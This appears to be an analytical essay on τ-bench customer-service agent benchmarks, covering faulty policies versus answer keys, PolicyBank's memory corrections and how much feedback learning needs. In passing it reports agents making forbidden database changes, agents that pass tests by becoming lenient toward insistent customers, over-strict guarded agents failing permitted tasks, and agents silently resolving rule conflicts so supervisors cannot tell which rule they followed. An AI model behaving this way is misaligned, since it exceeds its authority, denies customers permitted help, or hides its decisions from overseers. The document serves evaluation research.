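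Even so, the drop can't be very large for the agent with the clarification. Each of the three versions has seven airline tasks, and the agent's average pass rate across them is 0.90. If it passed every attempt at the simplified tasks and the different instances, it would still pass 70% of attempts at the complex variants.

### Would a more lenient agent do as well?

All four corrections loosen a rule, and every answer key in the four task families that Choi and colleagues publish in full includes a change to the database. An agent that had only become more willing to grant requests would therefore do better on the sister tasks without having learned which rule was wrong.

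An agent could pass some tasks by giving in to an insistent simulated customer. In Task 29-1, the customer's instructions say that both airports are in New York and that the change "should be allowed". In Task 7-1, the customer expects the insurance to cover a work conflict.

The original tasks provide a check, because many of them require the agent to refuse. *PolicyGuide* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) divides them into tasks where the agent has to prevent a forbidden change and tasks where it has to make a permitted one. In the airline domain, 24 of the 50 tasks require a refusal, but in retail only 7 of 114 do. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) shows the same contrast with an agent that does nothing, which scored 38% on the airline tasks in the original τ-bench and 6% on the retail tasks.

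*When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) ran GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini on τ²-bench to measure how often agents make forbidden changes. It counted the conversations in which the agent changed the database although the answer key contained no change. Without extra safeguards, this happened in 19.3% of airline conversations (58 of 300) and 0.8% of retail conversations (2 of 240). The airline tasks therefore give a lenient agent far more chances to make a forbidden change than the retail tasks, which offer very few.

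PolicyBank raised the airline scores on the original tasks from 0.66 to 0.70 for Gemini and from 0.62 to 0.69 for Claude. General leniency is unlikely to explain these gains, because an agent that had started to grant requests indiscriminately would have failed many of the 24 refusal tasks. In retail, failing all seven refusal tasks would lower an agent's average by only 0.06, and gains on other tasks could hide the loss.

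It is harder to detect leniency that is limited to the corrected rules. Each airline gap has an original task nearby that catches an agent that goes too far:

- **Certificate:** In Task 5, a regular member flying business class complains about a delay, and the agent should not offer compensation.
- **Airports:** In Task 13, a customer with a basic economy ticket wants to fly to Las Vegas instead of Los Angeles, and the agent should transfer the customer to a human.
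- **Insurance:** In Task 47, the agent should refuse to cancel for a friend's birthday.

Each of these tasks makes up only 0.02 of the airline average, so a single failure, such as PolicyBank's in Task 47, is hard to see in a score that also includes gains on the later parent tasks.

Task 5 also penalises an agent for making the right correction. An agent that drops the condition about changing or cancelling but keeps the rest of the clause would send this business-class customer $200 for four passengers and score 0. The hand-written clarification avoids the conflict only because it omits business class.

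Kang and colleagues show that an average score can hide large, opposing changes. They tested ToolGuard, which uses fixed program code to check an agent's tool calls, with a GPT-5.4 agent on the airline tasks. The success rate rose from 86.5% to 96.9% on refusal tasks but fell from 43.3% to 21.2% on the other tasks. The agent had become much stricter, yet its overall score fell only from 64.0% to 57.5%. A similar breakdown for PolicyBank, or Im's count of forbidden changes, would reveal a shift in the opposite direction.

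A fourth sister task in each family could test for leniency by having the user request something the corrected rule still forbids. In Muller's family, a regular member flying economy without insurance could complain about a delay. In retail, a customer could ask to exchange a perfectly good chair for an identical one. An agent would pass all four sister tasks if it had learned the right rule, but would fail the new one if it had only become more lenient.

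### Hints and a small sample

The reviewer's hints paraphrase the certificate and insurance gaps, which account for 18 of the 21 airline sister tasks. The airline result is therefore weak evidence of how well PolicyBank would find a fault that nobody had anticipated. The retail gap is a fairer test, because the nearest hint is only a general warning that policies can omit valid edge cases. PolicyBank scored 0.83 and 0.78 there, so it doesn't seem to depend entirely on close hints. But retail is the domain where the original tasks barely check for leniency, so neither domain avoids both problems. Choi and colleagues did not test PolicyBank without the hints or give the same hints to ReasoningBank.

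The effective sample is smaller than the number of conversations, because repeated attempts at the same task are not independent. Each airline score on the sister tasks comes from 420 conversations (21 tasks, five orders and four attempts), and each retail score comes from 180. In Im's study, the 2,160 conversations came from only 90 tasks, so Im calculated margins of error by resampling whole tasks instead of single conversations. Choi and colleagues give no margins of error. Their sister tasks also share rules. All nine retail tasks depend on the same exchange rule, so a single entry on exchanges can improve or spoil the results on all of them.

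In the airline domain, the certificate and insurance gaps each account for 43% of the sister-task score. Choi and colleagues do not give separate scores for each gap, so PolicyBank's 0.74 could mean that it passes about three quarters of attempts on every gap, or that it passes every attempt on the certificate and airport tasks but only 40% on the insurance tasks.

Collecting more contradictions from the same benchmark would be difficult because Sierra, which maintains it, has since fixed many of the original tasks. Researchers could instead deliberately introduce faults into a policy they trust. They would then know the required policy without inferring it from an answer key, and they could include rules that permit too much as well as rules that forbid too much.

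## How much must feedback say for each kind of learning?

A developer testing an agent can report a failed attempt with only "fail", or can add an explanation such as "compensation should have been offered for this task". Choi and colleagues argue that policy-gap resolution needs the explanation because "a binary signal is insufficient to identify which clause is incorrect". They say skill acquisition is different in this respect.

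### Counting the possible repairs

A bit is the amount of information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. A pass-or-fail result answers a yes-or-no question, so it carries at most one bit.

Cao counted 24 conditional "if" clauses in the airline policy. Suppose that exactly one of them is wrong, and that there are three ways to repair it: dropping a condition, adding an exception or widening a list. That makes 24 × 3 = 72 hypotheses. If they are all equally likely, finding the right one takes

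log₂ 72 ≈ 6.2 bits,

and therefore at least seven pass/fail signals, because six can distinguish only 2⁶ = 64 cases. The retail policy has 13 such clauses, which makes 39 hypotheses and at least six signals.

Reaching the minimum of seven signals requires tests that each rule out about half of the remaining hypotheses. An agent that tries one repair at a time would instead need about 36 tries on average and 71 in the worst case. Its first try has a 1/72 chance of success, so the result carries only about 0.11 bits. If a task fails because of two faulty clauses and passes only when both are right, there are 276 pairs of clauses and nine combinations of repairs for each pair. That makes 2,484 hypotheses, which require at least 12 signals.

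### What narrows the search

PolicyBank's reviewer also has the trajectory, so the 72 hypotheses are not equally likely at the start. For each failed task, Cao checked whether the agent had relied on a specific clause, whether that clause was ambiguous or silent, and whether a competent human could defend the same decision. When GPT-5 tells Noah Muller that a certificate requires a change or cancellation, the clause it relied on is clear. If the fault lies in that clause, only three hypotheses remain, which leaves 1.6 bits of uncertainty.

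Knowing how airlines behave narrows the search further. Suppose the reviewer thinks there is a 90% chance that the condition should be removed and a 5% chance that each of the other two repairs is right. The remaining uncertainty is about 0.57 bits, and the reviewer's first guess is right nine times out of ten. A learner that can read the trajectory and has sound expectations may therefore need only one failure to find the right repair.

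But a trajectory doesn't always show which policy clause is at issue. Muller never asks for compensation, so an agent can apologise for the delay and finish the booking without mentioning a certificate. A fail with no explanation would not show whether the agent had mishandled the compensation or the booking.

In *More Rules, Longer Lists?*, Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how much it helps to know what kind of rule to look for. Their agents write programs that count records, such as flight segments, under rules like "segments in review queue B8 are not counted". The agent knows that Lufthansa belongs to B8. During practice, the feedback shows that Thai Airways does too and that ITA Airways does not. The hidden rule is that B8 stands for the founding members of Star Alliance, so on the test the agent should also exclude United Airlines segments, even though the feedback never mentioned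 United.

With GPT-6-Luna, the best of six learning methods gained at most 5 percentage points over an agent that learned nothing. The methods typically stored Thai Airways as one more exception and almost never stored the name of the group. Qiu and colleagues also tested a fixed lesson explaining that such labels stand for named groups and how to use the evidence. The lesson did not name any group and only reduced the number of rules worth considering. With it, the three best methods gained 14.5 to 16.5 points.

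The stronger model, GPT-6-Sol, needed less help. With it, two of the methods learned from the feedback alone and solved 59% to 60% of the tests with unseen members, compared with 8% for GPT-6-Luna. The amount of information feedback must contain therefore depends on the learner as well as the rule.

### PolicyBank with less feedback

Choi and colleagues varied the feedback in the airline domain, with Gemini 3 Pro as the agent. These are the scores on the sister tasks and the original tasks:

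| Feedback | Sister tasks, pass^1 | Sister tasks, pass^4 | Original tasks, pass^1 | Original tasks, pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| Pass/fail only | 0.31 | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.52 |
| Pass/fail and explanation | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0.70 | 0.59 |
| Hand-written clarification | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.68 | 0.68 |

Pass/fail feedback raised pass^1 from 0.01 to 0.31, about a third of the improvement from the clarification. An agent that had learned nothing about the faulty rules would have stayed near 0.01, so the gain shows some learning, though Choi and colleagues call it marginal. Binary feedback is therefore not "insufficient" in the sense of being unable to lead to the right correction.

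If the claim is that a binary signal is not enough for reliable correction, the pass^4 of 0.00 supports it. None of the 105 combinations (21 sister tasks in five orders) passed all four attempts, since even one would have raised the score to 0.01. The scores for two and three attempts, 0.10 and 0.02, are also close to the 0.10 and 0.03 expected if each attempt had an independent 31% chance of success. This pattern would be expected if the reviewer guessed at the fault and guessed differently each time. With explanations, pass^4 was 0.48, well above the 0.30 that independent attempts would give, so the agent got some tasks right consistently.

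Wrong guesses may also have done some damage elsewhere. On the original tasks, pass/fail feedback lowered pass^4 from 0.58 to 0.52.

In principle, repeated signals could make up for how little information each one carries. The certificate gap has three parent tasks and nine sister tasks, so the reviewer has received 11 results by the time the agent reaches the last task, more than the minimum of seven. But the reviewer can combine these results only if the memory preserves what each one ruled out, because PolicyBank's reviewer doesn't see earlier trajectories.

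The hints in the reviewer's instructions may have raised the 0.31 figure, so it does not isolate the effect of one bit of feedback either.

It is also unclear how much the explanations revealed. Choi and colleagues give two examples. The first, that compensation should have been offered for this task, identifies the missing action but leaves the reviewer to work out which condition was wrong. The second, that compensation should be offered "regardless of modification intent", is the corrected rule itself. If most explanations were like the second, the developer had already found the fault and the reviewer only had to write it down. A fairer test of whether the reviewer can find the faulty rule would use only explanations like the first.

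### A theory of learning from language feedback

Xu, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees*, give a mathematical account of how the content of feedback affects learning. In each round the agent chooses an action and receives feedback in words. The action also earns a reward between 0 and 1, which the agent never sees. The aim is to keep regret low, where regret is the total reward the agent misses by not choosing the best action every time:

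Regret(T) = Σ (R_max − E[R_t]), summed over T rounds.

The agent considers a set of hypotheses, each a text describing how the environment produces rewards and feedback. It also has a hypothesis verifier, ℓ(a, o, η), which returns 0 if hypothesis η is consistent with feedback o on action a, and a penalty of up to 1 if it is not. The verifier can rule out hypotheses that the feedback contradicts, but it can't establish that a hypothesis is true. In the certificate case, a hypothesis could be a version of the compensation rule, and the remark that Muller should have received $50 would rule out every version that denies him that amount.

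The difficulty of a problem depends on its *transfer eluder dimension*. This is the length of the longest sequence of actions in which each action's reward is still uncertain when it is chosen, meaning that two hypotheses fit all the feedback so far but predict clearly different rewards for that action. The dimension is small if a few pieces of feedback settle the reward of every other action, and infinite if the feedback is random text.

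As an example, Xu and colleagues take a problem whose solution has L steps, with |S| options for each step. The reward is 1 only if every step is right. The last column of this table fills in the formulas for five steps with ten options each:

| Feedback | Dimension grows as | Five steps, ten options |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the whole solution is right | \|S\|^L | 100,000 |
| Which step contains the first mistake | \|S\| × L | 50 |
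| How to correct the first mistake | L | 5 |
| The full solution | constant | 1 |

If the agent learns only whether its answer is right or wrong, it may have to try every combination of steps. If it also learns where the first mistake is, it can fix one step at a time, so the difficulty grows linearly with the number of steps instead of exponentially. Xu and colleagues also prove that, by this measure, language feedback is never harder to learn from than reward, provided the verifier can use the feedback to distinguish any hypotheses that predict different rewards.

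The HELiX algorithm keeps the hypotheses that fit the feedback so far. If one action is best under all of them, it takes that action. Otherwise, it tries the action with the highest predicted reward under any of them. Over T rounds, its regret grows at most in proportion to T^(3/4) and the square root of the dimension, ignoring logarithms and factors for the size of the hypothesis set. The average regret per round therefore shrinks towards zero. In a version where Claude 3.5 Sonnet generated and scored the hypotheses, HELiX did better at Battleship and Minesweeper than the same model choosing its moves directly.

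A large dimension does not prove that a problem is hard. If the feedback includes the best action but no information about the other rewards, the dimension can be infinite even though the agent only has to follow the advice. The theory's guarantees require that the hypothesis set include the true hypothesis and that the feedback not be systematically misleading. The practical version assumes that a language model can propose plausible hypotheses and score actions fairly, which may not hold for every model. No one can calculate the dimension for a language model working on a real policy, so the theory cannot predict PolicyBank's scores.

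It also doesn't support the contrast with skills, since its main example, solving a problem in several steps, is a skill. If anything, the worst case is harder for skills, because the number of possible solutions to a task grows exponentially with its length, while the number of ways to repair one faulty clause grows only linearly with the number of clauses.

### Do explanations help with skills too?

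The ablation shows that explanations help PolicyBank with policy gaps. To show that policy gaps need explanations more than skills do, one would have to repeat it on execution failures and calculate

(0.74 − 0.31) − (E − R),

where E and R are the scores on execution failures with explanations and with pass/fail feedback. The first difference is 0.43. Choi and colleagues did not measure the second.

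Their original tasks are only a rough substitute. On these tasks, explanations raised pass^1 by 0.05 over pass/fail feedback, but the agent already passed about two thirds of them, so it had less room to improve. Seven of the 50 tasks are also parent tasks with faulty rules, which could account for the whole 0.05.

Several studies compare the two kinds of feedback directly on skills such as mathematics and programming, where nobody disputes the rules. In two of them, the model retries a question it got wrong:

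- Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Critique-GRPO*, trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics with right/wrong rewards. They then took the 29% of training questions that it still failed in all four attempts and gave it different kinds of feedback on its answers.
- Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Friction*, allowed models up to ten attempts at each question. After a mistake, the model either learned only that its answer was wrong or received comments from GPT-4.1 mini, which had the correct answer and, for some datasets, a full solution.

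In the other two, feedback changes the model's weights during training, and the model then has to answer without it:

- Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, trained Llama 3.1 8B with written critiques from a larger model. One of their methods teaches the model to produce its corrected answers straight away, and the other teaches it to predict the critiques.
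- *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) describes a method for programming tasks in which the same model, with error messages and any successful solutions in its prompt, acts as a teacher for the version without them.

| Study | Test | Bare result or reward | With richer feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Mathematics questions failed four times | 7.1% | 55.4% |
| Jiang and colleagues, Llama 4 Maverick | AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 46.6% | 73.3% |
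| Jiang and colleagues, Llama 4 Maverick | GPQA (science questions) | 85.9% | 96.5% |
| Song and colleagues | Knights and Knaves (logic puzzles) | 37.3% | 80.2% and 88.0% |
| Song and colleagues | MATH500 | 52.6% | 54.8% and 56.7% |
| *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* | LiveCodeBench v6 (programming) | 41.2% | 48.8% |

Richer feedback did better in every row. The two training studies changed the learning method along with the feedback, but both included checks that separate these effects. When Song and colleagues replaced the critiques with a sentence stating only whether the answer was correct, their first method did worse on puzzles and mathematics. The new method in the programming study normally judges each part of an answer separately, but it still beat ordinary reward training when the researchers averaged these judgements into one number per answer. The content of the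 feedback must therefore have contributed to the gain.

This undermines the second part of Choi and colleagues' claim. Models can learn skills from a bare result, since reward alone raised the Knights and Knaves score from 5.8% to 37.3%. But PolicyBank also learned something about faulty rules from bare results, and explanations led to more learning in both cases.

The two kinds of learning may still need feedback with different content. Zhang and colleagues also tried telling the model that its answer was wrong and giving it the right one, but it solved only 6.9% of the questions, no more than with "incorrect" alone. Only a step-by-step critique made a large difference. Knowing the right answer does not show a model where its calculation went wrong. For a policy gap, the right result can be most of what the learner needs. Once the reviewer knows that Muller should have received $50, it can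 look for the rule that forbids the payment. This difference would concern what the feedback should be about, not whether a binary signal is enough. A 7-billion-parameter model's trouble with mathematics is also weak evidence about how a leading model learns to serve customers.

More information in the feedback doesn't guarantee more learning. In the experiments by Jiang and colleagues, every model levelled off below the score it would have reached if it had used all the feedback. Most of the remaining errors occurred because models failed to use clear, accurate comments. PolicyBank's remaining shortfall could have a similar cause.

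*Reward Is Enough* (Song, Moeini and colleagues, 2025) appears to show the opposite. GPT-4.1 played the Game of 24, combining four numbers to make 24. After each attempt, it received its earlier attempts with numerical scores and no comments. After 50 attempts it had solved 90% of the puzzles, compared with 47% for Self-Refine and 44% for Reflexion, two methods that rely on written self-criticism.

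However, GPT-4.1 produced both the scores and the criticism, so neither added outside knowledge. The scores also gave more information than pass or fail, since the model rated each of four steps from 0 to 3, which provides up to two bits per step, or eight per attempt. The result shows that verbal feedback is not automatically better than numerical feedback. It fits the finding by Zhong and colleagues that skills kept improving with a teacher's feedback but not with the agent's own.

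### When a program runs without error

Some feedback comes from the software. A tool that rejects an unknown credit card returns an error, so the agent knows what to fix. But a program can also run without error and not do what its user intended. Vaccarino, La Malfa and colleagues call such a run a silent success in *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026).

They studied language models that translate a problem from English into a formal specification, which a separate program called a solver then works on. If e is the record of the run, the feedback z is

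z = the error message, if e contains an error; z = ∅, if it does not.

A specification that leaves out a constraint can run without errors and still solve the wrong problem. The feedback is then empty, so nothing prompts the model to revise its work.

A language model that reviews a translation for mistakes can raise false alarms, because it has only the problem text and the translation, with no correct specification to compare against. Across five benchmarks and four models, this kind of review broke 11.8% of the specifications that had been correct. Vaccarino and colleagues' system, DRAGO, instead uses fixed checks, such as whether the number of objects in the specification matches the number in the text. It keeps a revision only if the revision reduces the number of problems that the checks find. DRAGO broke 1.3% of the correct specifications, and its answers were on average 8.7 percentage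 points more accurate than those of the model-based review.

These mistakes are execution failures, because the text contains the right instruction and the translation departs from it. So execution failures can be silent too. A careful comparison with the text can reveal them, but it can't reveal a fault in a policy that the agent obeys.

A similar problem appeared in the same study's own test material. In Planetarium, a benchmark of planning problems, errors in generating the problem texts had made half of the texts in one group inconsistent with the reference solutions. This affected 58 of the 300 problems in the sample, so a model that translated every text faithfully could score at most 80.7%. Finding these errors required a comparison with the references, because checking the translations against the texts could not have revealed them.

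## When the policy and the answer key disagree, which one is wrong?

Researchers at five organisations have had to decide what to do when τ-bench's policies and answer keys disagree, and have reached opposite conclusions about the same customers.

When Cuadron and colleagues at Amazon found an answer key that broke a written rule, they corrected the key. They had reviewed every airline and retail task while testing SABER, a safeguard that makes an agent get the customer's confirmation before it changes the database, and they published the revised tasks as τ-bench Verified. Choi and colleagues, most of them at Google Cloud, knew about these corrections. They accept that in ordinary benchmarking such a contradiction is an annotation error and that the key should be changed to match the policy. But they wanted to simulate a company whose written rules lag behind its real ones, so they kept the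 keys and treated the policy as faulty.

Cao, at the travel technology company Amadeus, asked whether the disputed clauses have only one reading. Barres and colleagues, who maintain the benchmark at Sierra, revised individual tasks for τ³-bench. Princeton HAL's *Benchmark*, the airline page of a public ranking of AI agents, reports known problems in 24 of the 50 tasks, and the ranking's main results exclude those 24.

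### Loopholes and annotation conflicts

Cao began the audit by going through the policy clause by clause, with some help from a language model, before looking at any results. Cao flagged a clause if it did not cover a situation that could arise, left out an edge case, combined unclearly with another clause or relied on an unstated assumption. For example, a customer who changes flights must pay the difference in price, but the policy has no instruction for a customer who hears the price and declines. Cao then examined failed runs to see whether an unclear clause could justify the agent's decision.

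In this scheme, a loophole is a point where the policy supports more than one course of action but the answer key accepts only one. The fix is a clearer policy or a key that accepts several outcomes. An annotation conflict is a case where no reading of the policy allows the key's answer, so it needs a new key.

The scheme has no category for a clear rule that the company doesn't want. If every reading of a clause forbids what the answer key contains, Cao concludes that the key is wrong, while Choi and colleagues conclude that the clause is wrong. Reading the clause more carefully cannot settle this, because both sides may already agree on what it means.

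### Four disputed cases

Task numbers differ between versions of the benchmark, so the table matches tasks by customer, booking or item. For example, Noah Muller's complaint about a delayed flight is Task 2 in τ²-bench and Task 23 in the corrections by Cuadron and colleagues. A dash marks the cases that Cao's comparison with τ³-bench does not cover.

| Case | Choi and colleagues | Cuadron and colleagues | Cao | τ³-bench |
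|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certificate for a customer who keeps a delayed booking | Clause is wrong | Key is wrong: no certificate | Loophole | No certificate |
| Identical replacement for a broken chair | Rule lacks an exception | Key is wrong: exchange for a different option | Rule is clear | – |
| Switch from LaGuardia to JFK | Rule lacks an exception | Key is wrong: cancel and rebook | Loophole | Cancel and rebook |
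| Cancellation of an insured booking (Task 44) | Clause is too narrow | Key cancels too early | Annotation conflict | – |

Cuadron and colleagues deleted both Muller's $50 certificate and the $150 certificate for Ethan Martin, the customer in Task 27. τ³-bench also removed both, and it extended Muller's script so that he will never change or cancel his booking. His task is now almost the same as the simplified sister task by Choi and colleagues. But the key for that task includes a $50 certificate and the τ³-bench key includes no certificate, so an agent that has learned the rule from one task will fail the other.

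Princeton HAL also takes the strict side, listing certificates issued "without required preconditions" among its reasons for excluding tasks. But these verdicts are not independent. HAL's page links to the SABER paper, and Barres and colleagues credit Amazon's audit as a major source of their fixes, so one team's judgement may account for much of the agreement.

Cao argues that the clause must be ambiguous, because the original annotator and the later maintainers read it in opposite ways and a trained annotator would not misread a clear clause. The disagreement is weak evidence by itself, since annotators also make plain mistakes, such as the wrong passenger details HAL found in some keys. But Muller's and Martin's keys contain the same reading, which looks more like an interpretation than a slip. Cao would make the clause clear by adding a sentence to the policy that makes a completed change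 or cancellation a condition for compensation. The clarification by Choi and colleagues contains the opposite sentence, which would also make the clause clear.

**The chair.** Cuadron and colleagues changed the answer key so that the customer exchanges the chair for a different one. They say the customer wants the cheapest version, but in the script that Choi and colleagues summarise, the customer wants exactly the same model. Cuadron and colleagues have apparently rewritten the request as well. If so, the revised task no longer tests whether a customer can have an identical replacement. Cao regards the rule against identical exchanges as clear, so the old key would count as an annotation conflict. All three agree on what the policy says, and the only open question is what the shop wants. Choi and colleagues have a good argument that someone with a broken chair needs the same chair, although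 the shop's rules also let the customer return it.

In the original answer key, the agent changes the booking directly from LaGuardia to JFK, although the policy allows changes only if the origin, destination and trip type stay the same. Choi and colleagues point out that airlines routinely allow switches between airports in the same metropolitan area. Cuadron and colleagues call the direct change "brittle" and have the agent cancel the booking and make a new one. τ³-bench now uses the same solution.

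This correction depends on another disputed clause. The policy lists four conditions for cancelling: the customer booked within the last 24 hours, the airline cancelled the flight, the ticket is in business class, or insurance covers the reason. According to Cao, the list can be read as restricting cancellation itself or only the refund that follows, and GPT-5 read it both ways in different attempts at this task. If the list restricts cancellation, the new key is right only if the booking meets one of the four conditions.

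Cao classifies the task as a loophole because the policy does not specify whether an agent can cancel and rebook to achieve a forbidden change. But the audit's two readings lead to a refusal or a new booking, not to the direct change in the original answer key. By Cao's definition, the task is an annotation conflict, unless "destination" means the city rather than the airport.

The answer key for Task 44 has the agent cancel insured bookings for reasons other than health or weather. Cao holds that no reading of the policy allows this. But in the airport case, Cao accepts a reading in which the four conditions restrict only refunds. Under that reading, an agent could cancel an insured booking for any reason without refunding it, so at least part of the key might be consistent with the policy.

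Cuadron and colleagues also removed the cancellation from this task, but for an unrelated reason. They believe the agent should tell the customer how long the flights take and wait for a choice. So two auditors can agree that an answer key is wrong but disagree about how the agent should treat the next insured customer.

Ordinary business practice gives some guidance. It supports the answer key in the airport case, but on insurance it is closer to the policy text, since travel insurance usually covers a list of reasons and companies charge more for cover that lets a customer cancel for any reason. It would therefore be unsafe to assume in general that either the policy or the answer key is right.

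### Effects on scores

Cuadron and colleagues ran three models on the original tasks and on their revision, without the SABER safeguard. These are the averages over three runs:

| Model | Airline, original | Airline, revised | Retail, original | Retail, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 45.3% | 78.9% | 77.1% | 81.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 51.3% | 72.1% | 73.3% | 82.3% |
| Qwen3-Thinking | 49.3% | 58.5% | 64.3% | 66.9% |

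GPT-5 moved from last place to first on the airline tasks, only partly because Cuadron and colleagues corrected the answer keys. They also extended the customer's instructions, which had lacked necessary detail in 31 of the 50 tasks. In one task, for example, the customer asked to pay with "the credit card" but had two. The researchers also accepted more than one outcome for some tasks, such as either zero or three free bags on a new booking.

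Together, the two certificate tasks, the airport switch and Task 44 could account for at most 8 of the 33.6 points GPT-5 gained, even if it went from always failing them to always passing. Cuadron and colleagues do not report how much of the gain came from new keys and how much from clearer instructions. Their method of listing several acceptable outcomes would also work for a loophole. A key could accept Muller's conversation with or without the certificate, so the score would not depend on how the agent read the policy.

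Cao ran GPT-5, Kimi K2 Thinking and Mistral Large 3 four times on each task, using the older answer keys. GPT-5 passed 32.1% of attempts at the seven airline tasks affected by loopholes and 64.5% of attempts at the other 43. The gap was only about 5 percentage points for the other two models. If the seven tasks were simply harder, the strongest model would probably have the smallest gap. Excluding those tasks raises GPT-5's overall score from 60.0% to 64.5% and the other models' scores by less than a percentage point.

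The audit also measures how much the results vary between attempts. If a model passes a share p of its four attempts at a task, the variance is

p(1 − p),

which is 0 when all four results agree and 0.25 when they split evenly. The average was 0.110 for the loophole tasks and 0.068 for the others, or 1.62 times as high.

The way the audit selected tasks explains part of both differences. The second stage starts from failures, so a task that every model always passes cannot count as affected. Such a task stays in the comparison group, where it contributes a perfect score and no variance. Also, seven of Kimi's 16 failures on the loophole tasks were unrelated to the wording, because those runs ended in tool errors or missing data.

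Looking for high variance would also miss the certificate clause, because all 12 attempts at Martin's task scored 0 and the variance was therefore zero. Cao counts this uniform failure as further evidence of ambiguity, but one would also expect it if the clause were fairly clear and the answer key contradicted it.

Princeton HAL removes far more tasks, keeping only 26 of the 50. The 13 agents in its ranking average 44.4% on all 50 tasks and 62.0% on those 26. This implies an average of about 25% on the 24 excluded tasks, so many of them are not impossible. Excluding a task avoids having to choose its correct outcome, but it also means the ranking can't show how agents handle a rule that may be wrong.

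### Two tasks, one clause

Cao compared the task files from June 2025 with those from March 2026 and found substantive changes in 29 of the 50 airline tasks, including all seven with loopholes. The maintainers had changed customers' scripts and answer keys, but not a word of the airline or retail policy.

Two of the revised tasks depend on the same passage. The policy forbids modifying basic economy flights but allows every reservation to "change cabin without changing the flights". It doesn't settle whether an agent can upgrade a basic economy booking to economy and then change its flights.

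In Task 32, Ivan Rossi wants to replace a connecting itinerary with a nonstop flight. His revised script has him ask for the upgrade first and then the flight change, and the answer key includes both actions. In Task 45, a customer with a family emergency wants to move a flight. The revised script forbids the customer from upgrading under any circumstances, and the correct outcome is a refusal.

Cao regards these as opposite answers to the same question, which is a little too strong, because the second customer refuses the step that would make the change possible. A rule that lets the agent use the workaround only when the customer asks for it would produce both outcomes. Cao proposes almost that rule, but it is not in the policy. In the older version of Task 45, GPT-5 suggested the upgrade, carried it out and scored 0. If a customer in a future task accepts such a suggestion, the annotator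 will have to decide again whether the agent was allowed to make it.

The choice between revising the tasks and revising the policy also affects what an agent can learn. One sentence added to the policy would apply to every customer in this position. If only the tasks are revised, an agent sees the workaround succeed for one customer and a refusal succeed for another, and has to infer that the customers' wishes made the difference. It could just as well conclude that workarounds are acceptable for convenience but not in emergencies.

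### When no outcome is correct

Some contradictions have no single right answer. *DRIP-R* (Borkakoty, Pohl and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark built from ambiguities in Amazon's public return policy. One rule, for example, lets customers return items "in unused condition", which leaves open what counts as use. Each of the 40 tasks has at least two defensible outcomes among seven possibilities, which include a full refund, a replacement and a refusal. The researchers combined each task with ten simulated customers of different personalities and ran four models on the resulting 400 scenarios.

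All four models reached the same outcome in 4.2% of scenarios, and each reached a different one in 13.3%. The researchers also repeated a sample of scenarios and found that agreement between two runs of the same model ranged from 28.6% (GPT-OSS-120B) to 69.5% (GPT-4.1).

The 4.2% figure exaggerates how much the models differ, because four runs agree much less often than two would. If every run chose at random between two outcomes, two runs would agree half the time and four runs only an eighth of the time. The language model that graded the conversations matched human labels for the type of outcome in only 56% of test cases. If the agreement figures use its labels, some of the disagreement comes from the grading.

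Still, people had the same trouble. Two annotators who saw only the tasks and the policy disagreed substantially about which outcomes were plausible. When Borkakoty and colleagues gave the agents a definite rule for each ambiguity, their policy-adherence score rose by 0.26 on a five-point scale.

A developer who marks one of these outcomes as correct is creating a new requirement. An agent can learn the requirement from that feedback, but it could not have discovered it before the decision, because the requirement did not yet exist.

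### Who can say what is required?

Suppose, for simplicity, that an airline that wants a customer like Muller to have a certificate expects the agent to offer it. GPT-5's refusal then falls into a different category depending on what the clause means and what the airline wants:

| Meaning of the clause | What the airline wants | The refusal |
|---|---|---|
| No certificate without a change | No certificate | Success |
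| No certificate without a change | A certificate | Alignment failure |
| A certificate with or without a change | A certificate | Execution failure, through a misreading |
| A certificate with or without a change | No certificate | Right result, through a misreading |

The conversation is the same in every row. Careful reading can narrow down what the clause means, but only someone who can speak for the airline can say what it wants. In practice, the required policy π_req is a decision by whoever has the authority to set the rules, although it looks like a fact about the organisation in the definition of a policy gap. If nobody has that authority, the gap is undefined.

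Choi and colleagues treat the answer keys as evidence of what the original developers intended. If we instead take the current maintainers' intent as the airline's, the required policy denies Muller the certificate. The specified policy, read strictly, denies it too, so there is no gap between the two. In that case, PolicyBank's corrected entry on certificates, which helped it pass the sister tasks, is wrong.

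This does not invalidate the experiment as a simulation, because an agent can be good or bad at adopting a correction whatever its merits.

Outside the benchmark, Choi and colleagues expect corrections to come from "a trusted developer or QA engineer". Trusting someone to report that a run went wrong is different from trusting them to decide what the rule should be. An engineer may reliably notice that an agent cancelled the wrong flight but have no authority to extend the airline's refunds. PolicyBank's reviewer gives both kinds of feedback the same weight. QA staff also often work from the written policy, and a tester who did so would mark GPT-5's refusal as correct.

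Human employees have other ways to deal with an unclear rule. Borkakoty and colleagues mention discretion, escalation to a superior, audits and precedent. Cao compares the disputed clauses to statutes that courts interpret differently, and in law a higher court can settle the question. τ-bench has only a weak equivalent. The agent can transfer the customer to a human, but the transfer scores 0 if the answer key contains a certificate.

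Even after the right person has decided, the agent needs to know which text takes precedence. With PolicyBank, it can see both the original clause and a correction that contradicts it. Pandey (2026), in *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents*, tested three open-weight models on 52 similar conflicts, each between a stored memory of the user's preferences and a developer's written procedure. One conflict was over which of two servers to use. Neither source always prevailed, and the order in which the model received them affected which one it followed.

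Stating that the procedure takes precedence helped the two stronger models, but they still ignored the procedure in 3% to 10% of cases. In 89% of all runs, the model resolved the conflict without mentioning it. A supervisor who saw only the agent's messages from those runs could not tell whether it had followed the old rule or the new one.

### Mistaken and interested feedback

Choi and colleagues leave noisy and adversarial feedback to future work. A wrong answer key normally affects the score on a single task, but a memory mechanism turns the error into a rule for later customers. If the airline did intend to require a change or cancellation, PolicyBank's correction would make the agent pay $50 per passenger to every eligible customer who only complained about a delay.

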